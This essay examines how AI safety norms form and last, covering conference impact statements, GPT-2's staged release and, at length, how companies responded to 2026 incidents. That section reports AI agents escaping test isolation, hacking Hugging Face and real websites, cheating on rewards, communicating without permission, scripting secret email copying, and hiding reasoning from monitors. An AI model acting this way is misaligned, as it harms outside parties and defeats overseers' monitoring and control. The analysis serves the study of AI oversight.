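Conferences can turn practices that their members merely approve of into requirements. In 2018, a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht, then at Northwestern University, proposed that reviewers should expect authors to disclose the likely harms of their work as well as the benefits. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every author to add a statement on the paper's broader impact, covering ethical questions and future consequences for society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work, and the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement.

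Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements and found that authors differed widely in how specific they were and how they handled uncertainty. Some described who might be hurt and how, while others wrote a few general sentences or said that theoretical work had no foreseeable consequences. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from all the accepted papers, also found that authors varied widely in how seriously they took the exercise.

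Expecting much more in the first year would be unfair. Few machine-learning researchers have training in predicting social effects, and someone who proves a theorem about optimisation may have no idea who will use it. The studies could examine only what people wrote, so they could not show whether having to write a statement led anyone to drop or change a project.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Authors had to say whether they had discussed limitations and possible negative effects, and answer questions about matters such as data and computing power.

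NeurIPS was still using the checklist in 2025. ICML, another leading conference, has required impact statements since 2024, but it supplies a standard sentence for authors who think there is nothing to highlight, and many papers use it word for word. So the rule has survived into 2026 mostly as paperwork, which is a fair example of the mechanically followed good practices that the nuclear agency's advisers had warned about.

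Hecht's group proposed this change, the conference organisers adopted it, and thousands of researchers complied within months. The episode is evidence that a few people in the right positions can change a young field's rules very quickly, but weaker evidence that they can change its habits.

### Staged release

OpenAI tried to set a norm by example. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in the same style, and withheld the full version because people might use it to write fake news or spam. It released a small version first and larger ones in May and August. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave other researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

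Many researchers were annoyed when OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others said that academics could not check claims about a model they couldn't use. In August, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anybody could therefore download a substitute during the last part of OpenAI's delay, which lasted nearly nine months. By contrast, the geneticists' 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments worked because everyone able to do the experiments joined in.

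GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, so, as with recombinant DNA, it is hard to judge whether the caution was needed. Critics took the lack of misuse as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated the risk, while defenders could reply that the point was to practise on a weak model before a strong one arrived. By the time that practice was needed, commercial competition had changed what companies wanted from a release.

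Partnership on AI tried to turn the idea into general guidance. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* supported its 2021 recommendations in an editorial, and Meta cited them when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. Meta gave the full OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for it. In 2023 it restricted access to a newer model, LLaMA, in the same way, but somebody leaked the files within about a week. A few months later Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor. The guidance influenced at least one release, but it did not stop Meta from changing course soon afterwards.

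In 2026, the developers that still use staged release are mainly companies that keep their models on their own servers. They can give a few customers access first and widen it after watching what happens, which also suits companies that want to charge for access. A developer that publishes a model's files can't release it in stages this way, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied.

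In 2017, Avin praised the norm of open publication, which he saw spreading from company to company. By 2026, as Portfolio notes, the leading companies were publishing less and less at the main venues. Some safety advocates had argued for withholding dangerous results, but the companies more likely cut back because their results had become valuable. Open publication was an early norm, popular and apparently growing, but it gave way once companies had a strong incentive to ignore it. This is a problem for people who hope to establish lasting norms while a field is young.

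### Who caused the change?

Advocates and their donors were present at nearly every step after 2015, so AI offers no comparison case without their influence. The evidence is not independent of them either, since AI Impacts, whose surveys are the main record of researchers' opinions, received a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

There is a good argument that safety work would have grown anyway. In 2013, before FLI existed, researchers led by Christian Szegedy at Google found that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a neural network misidentify it. They were trying to understand networks, not to prevent a catastrophe, but their finding started much of today's research on robustness. Customers also want systems they can rely on. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that threw out a wedding ring because it was dusty, so a company has to solve a small alignment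 problem before it has anything to sell. And more people would have worried about AI as it improved, as Shah's colleagues at DeepMind did when they saw what newer models could do.

The opposing argument is that advocates got the work started earlier and directed it towards problems that customers don't notice. A company loses sales if its robot throws out customers' rings, but for now it loses nothing if its model would behave differently once it was powerful enough to get away with it. Researchers who entered the field because of AI risk were studying such problems long before any product depended on the answers. Chris Olah, for example, later did much to found the study of what individual parts of a neural network do.

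Most of the rise in support for safety research came between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, when advocates were busy and AI was improving fast, so either advocacy or progress could explain it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers brought their forecast of when machines would outdo people at everything forward by 12 years. If progress alone drove concern for safety, support should have jumped too, but it rose by one point. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because support was already high at 69 per cent and safety research itself was growing.

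The number of safety papers grew fourfold in five years, doubling about every two and a half years. If advocates only brought this growth forward by six months, about 13 per cent of the safety papers in any given year would not have existed yet without them. If they brought it forward by two years, the share is 43 per cent, and by five years, 76 per cent. Well-informed people could defend any of these estimates, because nobody knows how long the delay would have been. The figures also treat all papers alike, although advocates probably made little difference to work on robustness and a good deal to work on deception.

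The history of one technique shows how hard it is to judge the effect of safety researchers' work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked there because they were concerned about AI risk, showed that they could train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. One interpretation is that safety researchers invented the method years before there was commercial demand for it. Another is that any company selling a chatbot would soon have needed something like it. A third is that the method sped up the AI race by making chatbots useful, in which case the work may have done harm.

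Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk both invested early in DeepMind, and Musk helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015, partly out of fear of what AI might do in the wrong hands. If worry about AI led people to start the companies that are now racing, the effects of safety advocacy include some of the danger as well as some of the safety research. The race might have started anyway a few years later, with different companies in the lead and fewer people at them who had ever thought about safety. Nobody can say with much confidence whether that would have been better.

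## How AI companies responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents that occurred during security tests of their models, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Nobody had given the agents permission to enter outside systems.

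The incidents did limited harm but could clearly have done more, so they count as warning incidents. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If AI developers correct their mistakes once they can see them, they should have become safer after July. To judge whether they did, we need to know how they behaved before then.

### What the companies had promised

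In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it couldn't have those safeguards ready before reaching the next level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause.

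From its second version on, the old pledge included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Many people took the pledge as binding anyway, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help somebody make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

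Anthropic had hoped that governments would help once the danger was clear, but it concluded that this was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Its conclusion is useful evidence against the idea that rules follow capability without anyone pushing for them, though Anthropic also needed to justify giving up a burdensome promise.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic keeps the safeguards it already had, publishes safety goals that don't bind it, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund came to prefer this to a pledge they doubted Anthropic would have kept. They added that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. But they feared that other companies would copy the retreat from the pledge and not publish similar reports.

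Version 3.0 also dropped its references to hacking, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought hacking likely to cause a catastrophe. Hacking was the problem that arose five months later. Anthropic may still be right about catastrophes, but deciding in advance which dangers a norm should cover is evidently hard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

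### The grades before July

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

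The Institute's choice of indicators partly reflects its own campaigning. For example, companies gain credit for answering its survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Institute also admits that its method may undervalue safety culture.

Reviewers complained that companies hardly examined the risks of models while only their own staff were using them. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The July break-in supported the reviewers' criticism, because the model behind most of it was one OpenAI never intended to release.

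### What the companies did next

The table sorts the main responses into temporary measures, lasting changes of practice and rules from outside.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Temporary |
| By 18 August | OpenAI requires stronger isolation and wider monitoring of models in research | Lasting |
| By 31 August | Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Temporary |
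| From 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies | Lasting, if they keep the promise |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI again pauses training of its most capable models | Temporary |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October | Temporary |
| 29 September | Six AI and chip companies sign the White House accord | From outside, but voluntary |
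| By 23 October | OpenAI bars internet access when it trains its most advanced models | Lasting |

OpenAI's first pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks, and only for the latest models that the company meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI added that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said it was slowing down because of the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

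Still, OpenAI paused alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had. In the models of AI races, slowing down without such a guarantee is the difficult step. OpenAI took it after weakening its own pledge to pause, so pledges were evidently a poor guide to conduct. But a two-week pause gave rivals little time to get ahead, so we can't infer that OpenAI would accept a six-month delay.

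Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The lasting changes have running costs. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and it estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run those models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Nuclear engineers would recognise this kind of rule, which puts safety ahead of schedule without relying on anyone to be brave enough to stop the work.

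### Whether they repaired the causes

OpenAI found four tendencies behind its agents' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, continuing to work on tasks they couldn't solve, communicating without permission and taking on one another's goals. Isolation and monitoring limit the damage such agents can do but don't remove the tendencies. To do that, OpenAI has to change how it trains its models.

The company's investigators found that some of its training had reinforced the cheating. The company says it is improving its reward systems and training models to be more honest about what they have done. This is the kind of repair optimists predicted, because it addresses why the agents looked for answers in other people's systems.

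The best outside evidence of the result comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that began publishing its own tests in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Two of Anthropic's models cheated in 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan published no figure for the July model on the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether OpenAI repaired the fault or the newer model never had it to the same degree.

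The monitoring was less new than the August announcement might suggest. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails it already used in its products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. It hadn't applied them to the tests in question, where it thought the risk was lower. This fits Shah's picture of developers that can attend to only a few safety problems at a time.

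In the other incidents, models escaped onto the internet during tests that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had hired Irregular, an Israeli security company, to run. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference that human error and time pressure at his company were to blame. He said staff hadn't set up the isolation as intended and fixed it the same day.

Lahav has an obvious interest in calling the fault small, and he has published few technical details. Even if he is right, correcting Irregular's settings only blocked the models' access to the internet. It did nothing about what they did once online, which in some of the tests included hacking real websites. The episode also shows a risk in relying on a few specialist firms to keep AI companies safe, because four rivals used the same tester and were all exposed to its mistake.

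### Whether incidents continued

About a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training for 11 days. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

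The September incident is evidence that the August repairs were incomplete, but also that OpenAI had become more cautious, since a much smaller incident was now enough to stop training. The company had also started looking for weaknesses before a failure revealed them, which is the habit that auditors of a safety culture most want to find.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety fix had created a new problem, a danger Shah had warned about.

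The number of incidents can't show whether conduct improved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. Some of this activity took place before July, and the companies found it because they had begun to look. Telling the people affected is one of the habits of a safety culture. Disclosures could therefore rise for a while as the industry became safer, and a lack of them might mean that companies had stopped looking. Good safeguards may also later leave people with fewer failures to learn from.

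It matters more whether the monitoring will keep working. In November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, sources said some of these models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. A model that hides its reasoning would weaken OpenAI's monitoring system, one of the company's main lasting reforms, although the system also inspects the model's actions and internal activity. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that companies locked their systems down quickly while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

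### Companies without an incident of their own

If developers learned from one another's failures, companies that had avoided an incident should have changed too, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

The seven models that ranked best at avoiding cheating in Gray Swan's results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had been through public incidents. Google had too, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of cases. Grok 4.7, from xAI, which is not among the companies Bloomberg lists, cheated in 50.9 per cent. An incident at a company therefore does not guarantee that it will improve, at least on this measure.

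We can't tell from these figures which companies changed. OpenAI and Anthropic already had the best and second-best overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index before July, and xAI already had an F, so the gap in December may have existed before the summer. The two gradings also measure different things. A proper test would run the same scenarios on each company's models from before and after the summer.

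Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". Anthropic used the same phrase to describe what it hoped its original policy would encourage. This partly worked, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, but by the summer of 2026 all three companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

### Rules from outside

The main laws predate the incidents. In February, Anthropic cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice as examples of governments starting to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. All three drew on the companies' voluntary frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. A norm that one company introduced in 2023 had begun to turn into law within about two and a half years, but the pledge to pause was dropped before it could become law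 too.

The White House accord came after the summer's incidents. The companies that signed it accepted internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care is a reason to expect little from the accord without penalties.

Some penalties may come through the courts. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. If plaintiffs win, developers will pay for more of the harm they do to people outside the company.

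Investors have put less pressure on the companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors probably would not have paid that price if they had expected the year's incidents to ruin the company. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks' newsletter, led a public statement on Anthropic's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories.

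### How much credit the correction argument deserves

OpenAI's response supports the optimists more than many pessimists would have predicted. The company traced the behaviour to its training, published its findings, paused without waiting for rivals and accepted permanent drawbacks. It also acted quickly, with the restart on 1 October coming 74 days after the alert on 19 July. In the earlier calculation with three years left, a reform that quick would have a 75 per cent chance of finishing in time. A reform that takes two years, which is closer to the pace of the laws, would have a 39 per cent chance.

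But OpenAI could have started much sooner. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security fault on 5 July didn't know what the earlier signs meant. They closed the gap they had found, rebuilt the affected server and restarted the tests, but agents got out again the day they finished the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

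Much the same happened before Three Mile Island, when the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached the operators who needed it. Shah had remarked that it would be strange if nobody investigated. People did investigate, but they mistook the problem for an ordinary security fault. The optimists' claim that small failures come first held up well in 2026. They also claimed that people would notice and understand those failures, which happened only after agents had broken into another company.

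The response also drew on people who had prepared for such incidents. By 29 July, OpenAI was working with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and with the security firm CrowdStrike (OpenAI, 2026). In October the two non-profits disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the non-profits had not verified this.

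CrowdStrike would exist anyway, because companies have always needed help with break-ins, but METR and Redwood exist because some people worried about advanced AI years before it could carry one out. Without METR and Redwood, OpenAI would still have noticed the intrusion, since its own security alert caught it and Hugging Face had already made the attack public three days earlier. OpenAI would probably also have paused and strengthened its isolation. But fewer outsiders could have examined how the agents behaved or found the gap in the monitoring that OpenAI now relies on.

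## Why a young field may be easier to shape

Early preparation, such as the founding of METR and Redwood Research, can be useful later. Advocates of early action also claim more broadly that the same effort changes a field more while it is young. Five mechanisms could make this true. A young field has fewer people to persuade, and its newcomers learn from those already there. A determined minority may be able to change what everyone does, no famous scientists dominate the field yet, and few people have built on designs that later become hard to reverse. Several of these mechanisms depend more on a field's size or growth than on its age, which matters for AI because it is an old field that has grown fast.

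### Fewer people to persuade

The roughly 150 scientists at Asilomar in 1975 could argue in one room. People in a small field also know each other, so they are likely to notice when a colleague breaks a rule.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses a mathematical model to study whether AI researchers will follow ethical principles when each can leave the effort to others. The results suggest seeking cooperation in small groups, where it requires little sacrifice and people think the risk of failure is high.

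A young field usually meets the first two of these conditions. It is small, and caution requires less sacrifice before there are products to sell. But the danger often still seems remote, so people may not think the risk of failure is high. A serious accident can change that, but by then the field may be large and caution may require more sacrifice. A large field can also contain small groups, such as the organisers of NeurIPS, who changed the rules for thousands of authors.

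Changing a field's norms may not require persuading researchers one by one, either. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, argues that making concern for society normal throughout a research community will often work better. More researchers would then be willing to work on beneficial designs, and fewer would resist such work. If he is right, a field's size matters less than whether its members copy each other.

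### Newcomers who learn from those already there

People who join a field learn its habits from supervisors, textbooks and colleagues. If they learn its safety norms the same way, persuading one person early can influence many who arrive later.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a field has 1,000 members, 100 of whom hold a norm such as always reporting their own failed safety tests. The field grows by 30 per cent a year, so it has about 13,800 members after ten years. If newcomers adopt the norm in proportion to its prevalence, a tenth of them will hold it each year, and the number of holders will grow as fast as the field, reaching 100 × 1.3¹⁰, or about 1,380. If newcomers adopt it at half that rate, the number will grow by 15 per cent a year and reach about 405. In both cases, persuading 100 people at the start produces more holders by year ten than persuading 100 people in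 year ten, which adds only 100.

This assumes that nobody abandons the norm. The table also shows what happens if 5 per cent of holders do so each year.

| How readily newcomers adopt the norm | Holders after ten years if nobody abandons it | Holders after ten years if 5% abandon it each year |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its prevalence | 1,380 | 930 |
| At half that rate | 405 | 260 |
| Not at all | 100 | 60 |

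Early persuasion has a large advantage in the top row but none in the bottom row. If newcomers learn nothing from the original members, the early effort does no better than the late one, and it does worse if some people who hold the norm lose interest. The original 100 also count as a gain only if they would not have adopted the norm anyway.

The advantage comes from growth. If the field grew by only 5 per cent a year, there would be about 163 holders instead of 1,380, however young the field was. An old field that grows quickly offers the same opportunity as a new one. The number of articles on AI safety, which CSET defines broadly, grew by about a third a year between 2017 and 2022, slightly faster than the field in the example.

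Even in the best case, though, only one member in ten holds the norm after ten years, the same share as at the start. If newcomers adopt it at half the rate, the share falls to about 3 per cent. The norm can become general only if some of the people who don't hold it switch.

### How a minority can change a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority has to be to make everyone else switch conventions. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members played in random pairs. Both players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know the size of their group, but every group soon settled on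 one name.

The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name. They ran five trials with two groups each. Confederates made up at most 21 per cent of one group and between 25 and 31 per cent of the other. The smaller minorities all failed, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. The larger minorities all won over most of the other players. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

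This supports the idea that small fields are easier to change, but it is weaker evidence that young ones are. In the researchers' model, the share of people needed to change a norm hardly depends on the size of the group. A quarter of the 1,000-member field above is 250 people, but ten years later a quarter would be about 3,450.

The closest thing to age in the model is memory, the number of past rounds players consider when choosing a name. Longer memories raise the threshold, but it stays well below half even when players remember more than 100 rounds. So a long history makes a convention somewhat harder to overturn.

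The experiment also leaves out the main difficulty with safety norms. Neither name was better or harder to use, so players gained by switching once enough others had. But a company that delays a product to test it may lose money even if most of its rivals do the same. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold, and that people outside the laboratory can resist change more because they are attached to an established behaviour.

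Any two people in a group could also meet, as Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary material. AI researchers, however, spend most of their time with colleagues at their own lab, so people who hold a norm might be a majority at one lab and almost absent from another.

The AI Impacts surveys also do not show that AI research has passed such a threshold, because most of the researchers who favour more safety work have only expressed an opinion, while the confederates used the new name in the game.

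A field may be easiest to influence before it has conventions to overturn. *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) describes how norms form when nobody is in charge. Several alternatives compete, possibly for a long time, and none gets far ahead. Then one gains an edge by chance, and almost everybody quickly adopts it. During the competition, a small intervention might decide which one wins. But the winner need not be the best norm, and because the shift comes without obvious warning, reformers can't tell how long they have.

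### Leading scientists who deter outsiders

As a field matures, some of its members become famous, and outsiders with different ideas may hesitate to challenge them. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea in the life sciences. It identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared about 3,000 narrow subfields they had worked in with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

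After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Much of this extra work came from people new to the subfield. The extra work drew on different earlier research and was disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and within five years it had made up for the decline in the collaborators' output.

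Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars used control of grants or journals to keep them out. After a star died, however, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

This supports acting early, since a new field has no dominant figures to discourage people with unfamiliar safety concerns. But an increase of 8.6 per cent suggests that famous scientists slow outsiders down without shutting them out. Earlier studies cited by Azoulay and colleagues also found little evidence that established scientists are slower than beginners to accept revolutionary ideas. Persuading a senior researcher may therefore be no harder than persuading a student, and the senior researcher has more influence.

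The study may not apply well to AI. Most life scientists work in small, fairly independent subfields, and the researchers advise against extending their results to sciences organised differently. The most powerful AI systems come from a few large teams with very expensive equipment. Outsiders can't easily join these teams, whether or not a famous researcher discourages them.

Safety advocates who enter a field early can also become its dominant figures. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to keep their position "a bit too long". If the first safety researchers choose a poor approach, their success could discourage people who have a better approach.

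### Choices that are costly to reverse

The main protocol for sending email, designed in 1982, had no way to check that senders were who they claimed to be. Requiring a check would have been fairly easy when only a few hundred computers used the network. Once millions of machines depended on the protocol, replacing it was impractical. Engineers spent years adding checks on top of it, but criminals still forge senders' addresses. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "course setting" for setting a good direction before others build on it.

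Rules can also spread before anyone knows whether they are good. Baronchelli observes that when ChatGPT appeared, universities and scientific publishers had to take a position at once and watched what others did. He warns that standards may then come from whichever institution acts first or has the most prestige, even if others have better ideas. Several influential publishers, including those of *Science* and *JAMA*, quickly decided that ChatGPT could not be an author.

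Early rules can last even when they are bad, so lock-in increases the damage from a bad early choice as well as the value of a good one. Baronchelli gives the example of a British law of 1865 that stayed in force for 31 years. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each one to warn people with horses.

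Many early choices don't become locked in. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause less than three years after making it. No other company's products depended on that pledge, whereas email was hard to change because every machine needed to work with the others. Reformers who want a norm to last have reason to build it into something hard to remove, such as a technical standard, a contract or a law.

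### Rules, incentives and persuasion

Seth Baum's 2017 paper sorts ways to change researchers' conduct into two groups. *Extrinsic measures* act on researchers from outside, for example through regulations, penalties or funding. Their proponents generally assume that researchers would otherwise choose less beneficial designs, so these measures usually require compliance checks. *Intrinsic measures* are meant to make researchers want to build beneficial AI. Reformers can establish social norms, stigmatize harmful work, describe safety in ways that appeal to researchers, or ask respected colleagues to deliver the message.

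Baum argues that the success of a rule can depend on how people feel about it. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their pets generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Other rules can backfire by giving people a new reason to break them. Some people predict that banning the burning of the American flag would lead to more burnings, because burning a flag would become a protest against censorship.

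Ethics requirements at AI conferences carry a similar risk. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) warns that if organisers don't explain a requirement's purpose, researchers may do a poor job of evaluating their work and increasingly resist the requirement. Researchers already write under tight deadlines, and those at companies may feel pressure to discuss only minor risks that don't threaten their employer.

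A few respected researchers can start using intrinsic measures as soon as a field exists, but extrinsic measures need an organisation with some power over researchers, such as a funder or a regulator, and a new field may not have one yet. Persuading researchers early might also make a later rule easier to enforce, since more of them would already agree with it.

In his 2018 paper, Baum proposes starting with problems that AI researchers already recognise, such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. Concern for society could then become part of the field's norms, and researchers would apply it to more powerful AI as that became a practical matter. Some might also start to think about future generations once they were used to considering ethics.

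Baum's evidence that such norms would last is mostly an analogy to the durable norms against slavery, racism and sexism. Political movements and laws supported those norms, whereas AI researchers' norm of open publication weakened as soon as it became commercially inconvenient. Baum's proposal may still be the easiest way to begin, because researchers can agree that a self-driving car should stop for pedestrians without accepting any forecast about superhuman AI.

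### What happened in other young fields

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, looked for historical evidence about how donors can help a field grow, because the organisation was funding research on AI risk. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) found that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

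Of the successes he studied, he researched bioethics most thoroughly. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants and scandals over experiments on patients raised difficult questions, but most doctors did not want to spend time on them. Theologians and philosophers began to study the questions full-time. By the time government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these "bioethicists" had become the recognised experts, and some of the early laws and decisions they influenced still matter.

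Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The money supported two main institutes, which trained students, held conferences and published a leading journal and reference works. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one. Doctors had written little suitable teaching material, so instructors used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by early members of one of the institutes. Generations of medical students learned to think about ethics in the terms of the field's founders.

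This example is less clearly about a field's youth, however, because bioethicists took over an old subject. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that they succeeded because American medical societies had stopped giving authoritative guidance on ethics. European doctors faced the same new treatments, but their medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The established profession's neglect of ethics may have helped American bioethicists more than the newness of their field did.

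Another success was "law and economics", which uses economic reasoning to analyse laws. One organiser, Henry Manne, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 per cent of US federal judges had attended one. The field's early researchers also found important results easily. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. As with bioethics, the new ideas changed an established profession.

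Muehlhauser's main examples of failure are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonicists freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology want to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Both groups sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists resented the publicity and tried to keep the newcomers out.

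According to one cryonicist, biologists who studied the freezing of living tissue changed their society's bylaws to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser notes that he may be biased. Eric Drexler founded the field of nanotechnology and popularised its name, but when the US government set up its national programme, officials largely left him out and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

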